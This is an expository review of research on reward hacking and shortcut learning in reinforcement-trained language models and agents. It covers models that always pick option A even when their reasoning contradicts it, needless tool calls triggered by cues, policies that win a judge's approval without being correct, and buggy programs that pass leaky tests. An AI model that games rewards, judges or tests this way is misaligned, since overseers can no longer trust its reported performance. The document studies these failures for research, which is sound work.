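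Training can favour one of two policies even when both earn exactly the same reward. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that behaves like a mixture of fixed policies, where training adjusts only the share w of each. In their equations, the score used to compute policy i's share changes at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where rᵢ is the policy's expected reward and r̄ is the mixture's average. If two policies both earn the maximum reward, the score of the one with the larger share rises faster, so the ratio of its share to the other's keeps growing.

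A robot might read the order in 20% of runs, follow the label in 40% and guess in 40%. Reading and following both earn 1 and guessing among four shelves earns 0.25, so the average reward is 0.7. The score for following the label rises at a rate of 0.4 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.12, and the score for reading rises at 0.06. Under these equations, when guessing has fallen to 1% of runs, the robot follows the label in 88% and reads the order in 11%, although reading always earned as much as following the label. This picture is simplified because training a real network also changes the policies themselves.

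Barzdukas and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a language model fine-tuned on two invented characters. Alice answered multiple-choice questions under one heading and refused under a second, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions under the first heading raised accuracy there from 40% to 63%. On the same questions under the second heading, accuracy fell from 40% to zero. The model could still answer them, but it now always acted as Alice, who refused under that heading. Because the researchers trained both characters into the model, the experiment shows that such a failure can happen but does not show that it is common.

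### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

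An agent that runs from one end of a level to the other will pick up some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

Shah, Varma and colleagues introduced the term "goal misgeneralization" in their 2022 paper *Goal Misgeneralization*, and Langosco and colleagues adopted it in place of their earlier term, "objective robustness failure". Shah and colleagues apply it only to policies that keep the abilities needed for the intended goal but competently pursue another one. Their main example is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training, it learned to follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following,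 although it could observe the negative rewards. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Only following the wrong bot counts as goal misgeneralization, because the stuck agent had lost its competence.

Neither paper's definition determines which of several policies that fit the training cases an agent will learn. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so colour outweighed shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour in 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes. These conflicting results make a general ranking of features seem unlikely.

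For language models, researchers can estimate beforehand which policy training will favor. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments with GPT-2, a small early language model. The researchers rewarded it for continuing film reviews in a positive or negative tone. The right tone depended on a target feature of the prompt, such as a rating above 6 out of 10. A second, irrelevant feature, such as the word "review", always accompanied the target feature. The researchers measured how easily a classifier could learn to detect each feature from the model. The easier the target feature was to detect relative to the irrelevant one, the better the trained policy did on prompts that contained just one of them. The researchers discarded runs that had failed to learn the basic task and tested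 one pair of features at a time.

### When the right answer was always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, recreated the CoinRun situation in text. They turned school-level word problems into multiple-choice questions with four options, using a language model to write wrong answers that reflected typical mistakes. They arranged the resulting 1,266 training questions into an unbiased curriculum, where the correct option could be A, B, C or D, and a biased one, where it was always A. The questions and options were otherwise identical, and every label was correct in both.

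The researchers trained ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO under each curriculum, using three random seeds. The reward depended on the chosen letter and the output format, not on the reasoning. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct option in random positions, so about three quarters of the questions served as a crossed test.

After unbiased training, Qwen2.5 1.5B (1.5 billion parameters) reached about 67% accuracy and chose A 33% of the time. After biased training, it chose A 99% of the time and its accuracy was 26%, about what always answering A would give. Llama 3.1 8B had 82% accuracy and chose A 26% of the time after unbiased training, compared with 31% and 94% after biased training. Tests during training showed the preference for A developing as the models optimised the reward, so they did not simply start with it.

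The two largest Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, kept high accuracy and chose A at a low rate under the same biased curriculum. The arithmetic from the misreading robot example may explain why. A model that solves two thirds of the problems can raise its reward by half if it switches to A, whereas a model that solves nearly all of them has little to gain. Mishra and colleagues describe the two strategies as earning identical reward, which is true only for a model that solves every problem. Nobody has tested this explanation, and size alone can't account for the difference, since the Llama model that collapsed is larger than one of the Qwen models that didn't.

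#### Right reasoning, wrong letter

A model that has forgotten how to do arithmetic would also score badly on the test, so Mishra and colleagues looked at the reasoning. On a problem about the difference in price between two juice boxes, the biased Qwen2.5 3B correctly worked out $2, which was option D, and then answered A.

They call it reasoning-answer decoupling when the reasoning reaches the correct result but the model selects a wrong option. They measured it in two ways. A program compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and a language-model judge checked whether the reasoning supported the correct solution. The table gives the share of all test problems that each method counted as decoupled.

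| Model | Program: unbiased → biased training | Judge: unbiased → biased training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.2% → 28.6% | 11.4% → 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% → 19.3% | 5.7% → 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.2% → 4.4% | 4.0% → 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.2% → 1.7% | 2.5% → 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5% → 15.6% | 2.2% → 29.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.7% → 9.9% | 31.1% → 26.9% |

Both methods show large increases in three of these models, but of different sizes. The judge also finds decoupling in 31% of the Gemma model's answers after unbiased training, so it probably counts some ordinary mistakes as decoupling. The 65.9% for Qwen2.5 3B needs particular caution because the paper reports the same spread across seeds, two percentage points, for all four of that model's biased and recovered figures. One of those figures averages zero, which is impossible if the seeds vary, since a share can't be negative.

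The training schedule may also have contributed. The models first gave only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter. The biased models could therefore learn to choose A before they were trained to reason first. The schedule can't be the whole cause, because the unbiased models went through the same stages and the program counted little decoupling in them. But no run used only the final format, so it is unclear how often a model would override its reasoning if it had always written the reasoning first.

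#### Spread and recovery

The habit also showed up on questions unlike the training problems. On 50 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered A an average of 27% of the time after unbiased training and 77% after biased training. One seed of Qwen2.5 3B went from 34% to 82%. Fifty questions are too few for precise estimates, but differences this large are unlikely to be chance.

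A question about careers, which offered a choice between killing people for money and honest work, gave a cleaner crossed test. When killing was option A, the biased Qwen2.5 1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 samples. When the options were swapped, it never chose killing. The untrained and unbiased models chose killing in at most 4% of samples in either order. The biased model had learned to prefer a position, but a test with only the original order would have suggested that it preferred violence.

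Mishra and colleagues then trained the biased models for another 200 steps with shuffled options. According to the judge, decoupling fell to 0.7% in Qwen2.5 3B but was still 25.4% in Qwen2.5 1.5B. On MMLU, two of the three Qwen2.5 1.5B models still chose A about 84% of the time, and two Llama 3.2 3B models chose it 76% and 72% of the time. Similarly, Brown and Young found that their maze agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. Training on corrected cases can therefore restore performance on the training task before it removes the shortcut on other tasks.

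### Cues that trigger a tool

Choosing A is a whole answer. The imitation source tag from the first section influenced only an intermediate step, the decision to search the web. Yang and colleagues measured that influence by giving the trained model each test question twice:

ΔSearch = search rate with the cue − search rate without it

On mathematics problems, a positive ΔSearch means the cue is causing needless searches. The largest rise was 39.2 points, for the source tag on school-level problems. The same tag raised searching by 19.9 points on harder problems. An instruction to put the final answer between tags raised it by 9.5 points on school-level problems and 21.7 on harder ones, and the word "REFERENCE" in brackets raised it by 20.1 and 7.7 points, respectively. In control models trained without cues, searching never rose by more than 1.8 points.

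The model was also less accurate on school-level problems with the answer-tag instruction, scoring 81.6% compared with 93.4% without it. It searched on only 9.5% of the problems, so the searches can't account for the whole 11.8-point drop. The control model scored 89.2% with and without the instruction.

Each of these cues resembled something from search and appeared with factual questions in training. Three other cues resembled programming, such as a header from a Python notebook, and appeared with mathematics problems, for which the model could run Python. These three produced no clear rise in needless Python calls. Yang and colleagues then swapped the two sets of cues. Each cell of the table shows the range of rises in needless tool calls across three cues and two tests.

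| | Cue accompanied factual questions | Cue accompanied mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Search-like cue | +7.7 to +39.2 points | −1.2 to +2.2 points |
| Programming-like cue | 0.0 to +3.5 points | −0.3 to +5.2 points |

Control models without cues rose by up to 5.3 points in the Python tests, so only the top left cell contains a clear effect.

#### Do only well-learned tools attract shortcuts?

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well the model uses each tool. Over 30 training steps, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%. They conclude that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well, and that the shortcut is stronger when the cue's meaning suits the tool.

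The evidence for the competence claim is thin. The runs used two tools, each tied to one kind of question, so the well-learned tool also differed from the other in its purpose, training questions and test questions. Testing six cues does not help much, because all six involve the same two tools. All the runs also started from the same model. To separate competence from the other differences between the tools, someone would have to teach the same model to use Python successfully, perhaps on easier problems, and then repeat the test with the same cues.

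The timing is also ambiguous, because the model learned to search during the same 30 steps in which the shortcut formed. The model may have linked the cue to whatever behaviour training was strengthening at the time, and it might not form a shortcut around a tool it had mastered long before. In the option-A experiment, more capable Qwen models were less susceptible. The two results are compatible if skill at the task makes a shortcut less useful while practice with a tool gives the cue a behaviour to trigger, but no experiment has varied both task skill and tool practice.

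#### Cues without meaning

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the role of meaning more directly. The researchers used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model to rate the quality of pictures, rewarding ratings close to the average human score. They added one of two versions of a cue to each prompt. For about 90% of the training pictures, the cue matched the picture's quality, with one version for high-quality pictures and the other for low-quality ones. They trained control models on the same pictures and cues, paired at random.

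The figures below are rank correlations between the model's ratings and the human scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The control models scored between 0.814 and 0.825 in every condition.

| Cue | Paired as in training | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.821 | 0.799 |
| "Good" or "bad" source | 0.881 | 0.781 | −0.027 |
| Suggested rating of 4.5 or 1.5 | 0.878 | 0.760 | −0.011 |
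| Neutral sentence, repeated eight times or given once | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.594 |

With all four cues, the trained model scored higher than its control on the familiar pairing and lower when the researchers reversed it. The effect of the letters is small and rests on one pair of training runs. Like the letters, the repeated sentence has no bearing on quality, but reversing its pairing lowered the model's score by almost 0.3. A cue's meaning therefore strengthens a shortcut but isn't necessary for one. The experiment also involved no tool, so the competence claim can't be a general condition for shortcuts.

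Removing the letters or the repeated sentence left the model level with its control. A neutralised test alone would therefore have cleared both models.

#### How many exceptions it takes

For the answer-tag instruction, Yang and colleagues also varied the share of questions with the cue that called for a search. At 100%, as in their main experiments, needless searches rose by 21.7 points on the harder problems and 9.5 on the easier ones. At 80%, the increases were 11.7 and 8.4 points, and at 70% there was no increase on either set. Yang and colleagues suggest a threshold near 80% but leave open whether it applies to other cues. The threshold is a rough estimate even for this cue, because they ran each level only once and tested none between 70% and 80%.

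Other experiments differed widely in how much they had to weaken the correlation to discourage the shortcut. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept heading for the corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area. Cruz and colleagues found that the number of exceptions needed depended on how hard the target feature was to detect. For three of their tasks, in order of difficulty, the irrelevant feature had to appear without the target in 1%, 5% and 50% of the training examples before the policy learned to ignore it.

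An engineer can't infer from these figures how many exceptions a new task will need. Shah and colleagues describe a case where the length of the training runs mattered instead. Agents trained on 25-step runs, with monsters nearly always present, learned to collect protective shields and kept collecting them when the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step runs had experienced periods without monsters and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps used in the test.

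### Can a judge supervise the choice of tool?

If the training cases are the problem, the obvious remedy is to break the link between cue and tool, but someone must first notice the cue. Yang and colleagues tried a remedy that doesn't require knowing the cue. They had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary, and they subtracted 0.5 from the agent's reward for each unnecessary call, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The cue's effect on searching in mathematics problems fell to between 0 and 0.3 points, and overall accuracy did not fall.

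The penalty changes the returns that were equal in the proof above, because a needless search now lowers the return even if the answer is right. But part of the problem now lies in the judge, where the first explanation applies. A policy can avoid the penalty in two ways without choosing tools well.

The simplest policy is never to call a tool, since the judge penalises unnecessary calls but not missing ones. The published results for this reward cover only mathematics tests, where a model that had stopped searching altogether would look perfect. The reward for correct answers works against this policy. If a search raises the chance of a correct factual answer by 30 percentage points, it is worth making unless the judge wrongly penalises more than 60% of such searches, because the expected penalty at 60% is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It is not yet known whether the trained model still searched when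 it should have, but a test on factual questions would settle this. The concern is plausible, because *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that prompts discouraging unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones.

The agent could also persuade the judge, because it writes the search query that the judge reads along with the question and the tool's name. A query phrased as a request for an essential fact might pass. Models have exploited judges that mark whole answers in a similar way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a model on school-level mathematics to win the approval of a judge that had no reference answers. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed near 20%. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that judges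 that reason first were harder to exploit, though not immune.

The tool judge is harder to trick this way. It rules on a narrow question, sees only a short query, and can never add to the reward, so the agent gains nothing by making extra calls that look useful. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) also uses fixed rules that can subtract reward for repetition but never grant any, because an agent might otherwise rerun one test command several times to convince a judge that it was retrying a repair. Zhou found that making the judge commit to its own answer before assessing the model's cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. A tool judge could attempt the question unaided in the same way before it reads the query.

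### A penalty that makes a shortcut fade

A penalty can also be too strong. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, varied the strength of a penalty while training an eight-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos. The shortcut was to answer without using the order of events. To test for it, Xu asked the model 640 five-option questions about order, each once with the original video and once with the frames shuffled. If the answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on the order.

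Without a penalty, the share of unchanged answers stayed at 75–78% for about 16 steps, rose sharply until about step 24 and levelled off at 91%. A second run with another seed followed almost the same curve. The high initial share suggests the model made little use of the order even before the rise, or that many questions could be answered without using the order.

Xu then subtracted a penalty λ whenever the model answered correctly and gave the same answer to the shuffled video. A correct answer was worth 0.9 and the right format 0.1, so a well-formatted correct answer earned 1 − λ if the model gave the same answer to the shuffled video and 1 if it didn't. A well-formatted wrong answer earned 0.1.

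| Penalty λ | Reward: correct, same answer after shuffling | Reward: wrong answer | Final share of unchanged answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 91% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 67% | 61% |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.1 | 48% | 55% |

With a stronger penalty, the shortcut was weaker but still present. With λ at 1, the share of unchanged answers rose to about 89% and then fell to 67%, so the shortcut formed and then partly faded under a constant penalty.

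Xu attributes the loss of accuracy to the removal of correct answers that the model had reached without watching properly. But in the reward table, a wrong answer earns more under either penalty than an answer that stays correct when the frames are shuffled. If a single frame is enough to answer a question, the model therefore earns more by answering incorrectly. The penalties were meant to correct an ambiguous set of training cases, but they may have lowered accuracy by introducing a faulty reward.

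The penalty and the test also use the same kind of shuffling. A model could get the full reward by answering correctly on the original video and changing its answer whenever the frames look out of order, without understanding the events any better. A test that alters the video in a different way, such as reversing it or replacing the middle, would help rule this out.

Timing seemed to matter as well. Xu took the unpenalised model at three points and trained each copy for 50 more steps with λ at 1. The share of unchanged answers fell to 60% when the penalty started before the sharp rise, ended at 74–78% when it started during the rise, and remained at 78–88% when it started afterwards. This fits the incomplete recovery of the option-A models. It fits less well with Xu's run in which the same penalty applied from the first step, where the shortcut still formed before fading. All the penalised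 runs used one seed and one model, so the evidence for acting early is suggestive at best.

### When the gap should open

If the training cases fit more than one policy, neither rescoring the training outputs nor testing fresh cases from the same source should reveal a problem. The CoinRun agents did collect the coins they earned reward for, and every A that earned a reward in the biased curriculum was the correct answer. The gap should appear only when a test separates the artifact from the task, and in a crossed test the errors should be the ones a policy relying on the artifact would make.

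The image-rating experiment fits this prediction most closely, because it changed the pairing but kept the pictures the same. Each model did better than its control before the reversal and worse after it, whereas a real improvement in judging pictures would have remained. The option-A models show the same pattern in their errors, in which they overwhelmingly chose one letter. A lower score alone would be weaker evidence, since game-playing agents and robots can also fail a changed test because the change itself disrupts their behavior.

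The prediction concerns only outputs, so a checker that reads more than the output may find signs of a shortcut earlier. In the biased curriculum, a model that always answers A will sometimes reach a wrong number in its reasoning and still pick the correct letter. That mismatch is visible in the training records, but the label-following robot leaves no comparable sign.

This explanation also leaves open where the winning policy comes from. Before training, changing the suggested rating from 1.5 to 4.5 raised the image model's own rating by 0.82 points on average, so reinforcement learning could build on an existing tendency. Swapping the letters A and B changed the model's rating by about 0.01 points, in the opposite direction to the effect that training later produced.

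## Third explanation: training selects errors the model already made

According to the third explanation, the errors that training reinforces are usually ones the base model already made, like the image-rating model's existing tendency to favor a suggested rating. Training makes every kind of output that earns reward more frequent, including these errors. Part of the reward gain therefore doesn't reflect real improvement, but the model has not learned a new bad habit.

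A short proof shows that an idealised form of training selects errors the model already made. An experiment with small code-writing models found much the same, although training changed those models only slightly.

### Training as a filter

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when a policy departs from its base model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model writes output y, and π(y) the probability that the trained policy does. The divergence is

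KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum goes over all outputs. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. With r(y) as the reward and β as the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π₀)

Now consider the policy

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) gives β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z, and putting that into the objective turns it into

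β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. It multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. Two outputs with the same reward therefore keep the same relative odds, whether they are right or wrong.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, applies this to a verifier that returns 1 or 0. The base model's probabilities are multiplied by one factor for all accepted outputs and by a smaller one for all rejected outputs. As the penalty weakens, the policy approaches the base model restricted to accepted outputs. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use this restricted model as the explicit target of a training method.

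Suppose the base model answers a prompt correctly 30% of the time, gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts 10% of the time, and gives an answer that the verifier rejects 60% of the time. The table shows the best policy as the penalty gets weaker.

| Penalty strength β | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected | False positives among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
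| 1 | 48% | 16% | 36% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Approaching 0 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 25% |

In the limit, the pass rate has risen by 60 points and accuracy by 45, so the lost gain is 15 points, a quarter of the total. Under pure filtering, the lost share of the gain on a prompt always equals the share of false positives among the base model's accepted outputs.

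Wrong but accepted answers have become two and a half times as common, but so have correct answers, so the ratio between them has not changed. An engineer who counted only the wrong but accepted answers might conclude that the model had learned to exploit the verifier.

#### When the overall share rises anyway

Li and colleagues point out that filtering leaves the share of false positives fixed for each prompt but can change it across a set of prompts. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of the base model's answers to an easy question, all of them correct, and 10% of its answers to a hard question, half of them correct. With equal numbers of answers to each question, false positives make up 5.6% of the accepted answers. After filtering, the verifier accepts every answer to both questions. The overall share rises to 25% because the hard question now contributes half of the accepted answers, although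 neither question's own share has changed. In a small model that Li and colleagues trained on multiplication, filtering alone would have raised the overall share by 5.7 points. A rising overall share is therefore weak evidence of learned exploitation unless someone has compared each prompt's share before and after training.

#### What happens without the penalty

A policy that always wrote the same wrong but accepted answer would have the same perfect pass rate as the filtered model, so reward alone does not distinguish the two. Dymetman shows that the penalty favors the filtered model, because it is the closest to the base model of all the policies that write only accepted outputs.

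Many developers now train with a tiny penalty or none, so the odds between equally rewarded outputs can shift. In the previous section's example, the robot at first followed the label twice as often as it read the order. A filter would keep that two-to-one ratio, but the ratio grew to eight to one under the equations of Barzdukas and colleagues, which have no penalty.

A weak penalty may not help, because the network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman demonstrated this with three-symbol sequences and a verifier that accepted the nine whose first and last symbols matched. The model generated the last symbol without access to the first. With a weak penalty, it put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. If the verifier had wrongly accepted that sequence, nothing in the reward would have shifted probability to other sequences.

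The filter is therefore best used as a baseline for real training. Li and colleagues used it this way and found that real training departed from the baseline in both directions.

#### Selection without any training

The same inflation can appear without any training. In best-of-N selection, a developer samples N outputs and keeps the one that scores best. With the base model from the table and N = 8, the verifier accepts at least one output 98% of the time, and a randomly chosen accepted output is wrong a quarter of the time. Zhou found that a judge's scores also rose above true accuracy under best-of-N selection in programming and competition mathematics. A gap between reward and accuracy therefore does not prove that a policy has learned to exploit its judge.

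### The evidence from correct answers

If training mostly selects among answers the model already gave, it should do so for correct answers as well as errors, and much of the literature is about correct answers. Researchers test this by giving a model many tries at each problem. A base model that succeeds once in 50 tries can already solve the problem, so training only has to make that success more frequent.

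In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found that training raised accuracy on the first try from 58.0% to 61.3%. The base model already solved 94.5% of the problems at least once in 256 tries, and the trained model solved 96.9%. They also trained simple classifiers to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored between 0.80 and 0.84 at all 13 points they checked during training, so training had not noticeably sharpened the model's representation of mistakes.

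Other results fit the filter less well. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found that trained models often did better than their base models when given a few tries but worse when given many. A pure filter would never make a correct answer less likely on a problem it was applied to. The decline looks more like Dymetman's collapse onto a few outputs, which is still selection, but less faithful.

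*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable during training. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve many of these problems on rare tries, though some may reflect a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new chains of reasoning out of simple steps the model has already mastered. If so, training could also combine simple steps into new errors, and counting how often the base model makes the complete error would miss them.

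### An experiment with leaky tests

Most of this concerns idealised training or correct answers. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) directly examines what happens to errors that a verifier accepts. The training tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, which is few enough that some wrong programs pass. A later project, MBPP+, generated about 105 extra tests per exercise.

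Zhang trained one group of models with the original tests as the reward (the leaky arm) and, for a second group, replaced them with the extra tests (the hardened arm). Both arms used the same base model, exercises, random seeds and amount of compute. The main runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on 250 exercises for 400 steps of GRPO, with five seeds per arm. Zhang then repeated the procedure with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B. None of the runs penalized the model for moving away from the base model, so the filter proof doesn't strictly apply to them.

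Zhang preregistered the experiment, writing down the main questions and the criteria for answering them before the relevant data existed. The results that answer those questions are confirmatory. The others are exploratory and deserve less confidence, because Zhang chose those analyses after seeing the data.

#### The effect on ability

The main confirmatory question was whether the leaky reward made the models worse programmers. Zhang scored both arms with extra tests on 292 held-out exercises, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. A loss of less than 1.5 points would be acceptable.

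After 400 steps, the hardened Qwen models were ahead by 0.20 points, and the upper 95% bound on the gap was 0.75 points, which met the criterion. The pooled result for each of the other two models also stayed within the margin, although Llama's bound exceeded 1.5 points on the MBPP exercises alone.

Training improved the Qwen models by only about 2 points on average across the held-out exercises, so the 0.75-point loss that this bound allows would be more than a third of the improvement. According to Zhang, the design could not reliably detect a true gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

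During training, meanwhile, the leaky arm collected 8.37 points more reward than the hardened arm. Call a program suspect if it passes the original tests and fails the extra ones. Suspect programs made up 8.82% of everything the leaky arm wrote, enough to account for the whole difference. (The paper once gives this figure as a share of the rewarded programs, but its counts fit a share of all programs. Among rewarded programs, the share was about 15%.)

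The 8.37 points are a difference between two sets of tests, not a gain from training. Before training, about 15% of the base model's accepted programs were already suspect. That share averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of the leaky arm's training and 15.2% in the last. If it stays at 15%, training adds about 1.5 points of inflation for every 10 points of reward gain, and the rest of the inflation was there before training.

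#### An audit before training

If training only selects errors the model already made, we should be able to predict before training where the reward will leak. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the base model and ran both sets of tests on them. An exercise's leakiness is the share of its accepted programs that fail the extra tests.

| | Status | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder | Llama 3.2 |
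|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leakiness and the suspect share in training | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Suspect share on leaky exercises minus share on the rest | Confirmatory | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Suspect programs that contained real bugs | Exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

For Qwen, the correlation was almost the same (0.79) after adjusting for exercise difficulty. On the 77 exercises the audit marked as leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were suspect, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. About half of all suspect programs came from just 18 exercises. An engineer could find most of the leakage with one round of sampling, without a training run.

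The audit predicts exposure, not harm to ability. On the held-out exercises it marked as leaky, the hardened arm ended 1.6 points ahead for Qwen but 1.4 points behind for DeepSeek-Coder. Both figures are exploratory, and together they don't clearly show that leaky exercises damage ability.

#### How many of the errors were real

A correct program can fail an extra test. In one exercise, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The expected answers in the extra tests come from a reference solution with a bug, so the expected answer for "Aaa" is 0 when it should be 1. Of the 102 extra tests for that exercise, 48 have the wrong expected answer.

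Zhang therefore classified all 2,821 suspect programs from the Qwen runs under written rules and found real bugs in 47.57% of them. The uncertainty range is wide, 36.4% to 60.5%, because the programs cluster in a few exercises. Earlier versions of the rules gave 68.84% and then 59.91%, and each revision could only lower the figure because it could only remove programs from the count of real bugs. The other suspect programs failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, unclear instructions or time limits. About half of the inflated reward therefore went to programs with real bugs.

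The hardened reward also had faults, which may have narrowed the difference between the arms. Still, replacing the tests mainly made the reward a better measure and did little to improve the models' ability, as we would expect if training only selected errors the models already made.

#### The same errors before training

In an exploratory base-model control, Zhang picked 11 exercises on which the trained models kept producing a characteristic wrong output. Zhang then drew fresh samples from the three base models to check whether they already produced that output. For both the base and trained models, the comparison used only programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones.

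On 9 of the 11 exercises, the characteristic output was at least as common among the base models' suspect programs as among the trained models'. Other ways of combining the three models gave 7 or 10 of 11. Among all programs, the output was rarer in the base models than in the trained models on every exercise. Restricting the comparison to suspect programs matters for the same reason as in the worked example, where false positives rose from 10% to 25% of all outputs but stayed at 25% of accepted outputs.

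At least five of the 11 exercises are poor examples of error, because most of their suspect programs were classified as due to faulty tests, unclear instructions or slow running. Leaving those five out doesn't weaken the result, because the base models matched or exceeded the trained models on five of the other six.

Two further exploratory checks support the same conclusion. In 12% to 14% of the groups that contained an accepted program, every accepted program was suspect, so in those groups GRPO pushed the model only towards suspect programs. Despite this steady push, the suspect share of rewarded programs stayed flat for Qwen and Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder.

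Zhang also measured, for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama, whether training had raised the probability of suspect programs more than that of good ones. After correcting for length, Zhang found no detectable difference, but the smallest detectable difference was between 0.001 and 0.0024 per token in log-probability. In a 100-token program, a difference that size would shift the odds by 10% to 27%, so the measurement could have missed moderate amplification.

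#### How far the result reaches

Perhaps 400 steps were too few for exploitation to develop. Zhang preregistered a follow-up with 800 steps and three new seeds per arm for the two smaller models, and the results did not meet the criterion for growth in exploitation. This is solid evidence against growth for DeepSeek-Coder, since the test would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because the test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run. The follow-up also reused the same 250 exercises.

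Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short exercises and short training. The gains were also small, and training that barely changes a model has little chance of creating a new behavior.

The suspect programs read like honest attempts, and a search for known cheating techniques found none. Each error earned reward only on its own exercise, so a model could not learn one trick and use it everywhere. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the errors did not grow, but they have not tested this on Zhang's models.

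### What sampling the base model should reveal

An engineer can test the selection view for almost any reward by sampling the base model on the training prompts, keeping only the outputs that earn the reward, and comparing them with the trained model's rewarded outputs prompt by prompt. If training only selected, the faulty behaviour should make up the same share of both sets. A clearly higher share in the trained model's set means that training did more than select.

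This explanation also applies to shortcuts, because the filter treats correct outputs with the same reward alike. If half of the base model's rewarded runs follow the yellow label, half of the filtered model's runs will too. The engineer can't identify those runs from their final answers, so another method is needed.

Detecting rare behaviour takes many samples. If filtering keeps only accepted answers, a base model that gives a correct answer 1% of the time and a wrong but accepted one 1% of the time will end up wrong half the time. It takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing that wrong answer once, and 16 samples would miss it 85% of the time. Programs written during training revealed leaks in 74 exercises that Zhang's 16-sample audit had marked as clean. On three such exercises, more than half of the rewarded programs were suspect. The base model had passed the original tests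 only one to four times on each of those three, so the audit had few passing programs to check.

The filter result also covers only the training prompts, so it doesn't show what the policy will do on a crossed test, where the outcome depends on how the network generalises. The engineer should therefore run the base model on the crossed test too, since any preference it already shows there can't have come entirely from training.

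The base model's rate of faulty behaviour also doesn't reliably predict how quickly that behaviour will spread during training. In the coding experiments in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), models that exploited their tests more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where exploits made up half of their outputs.

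## Does training create shortcuts or only select them?
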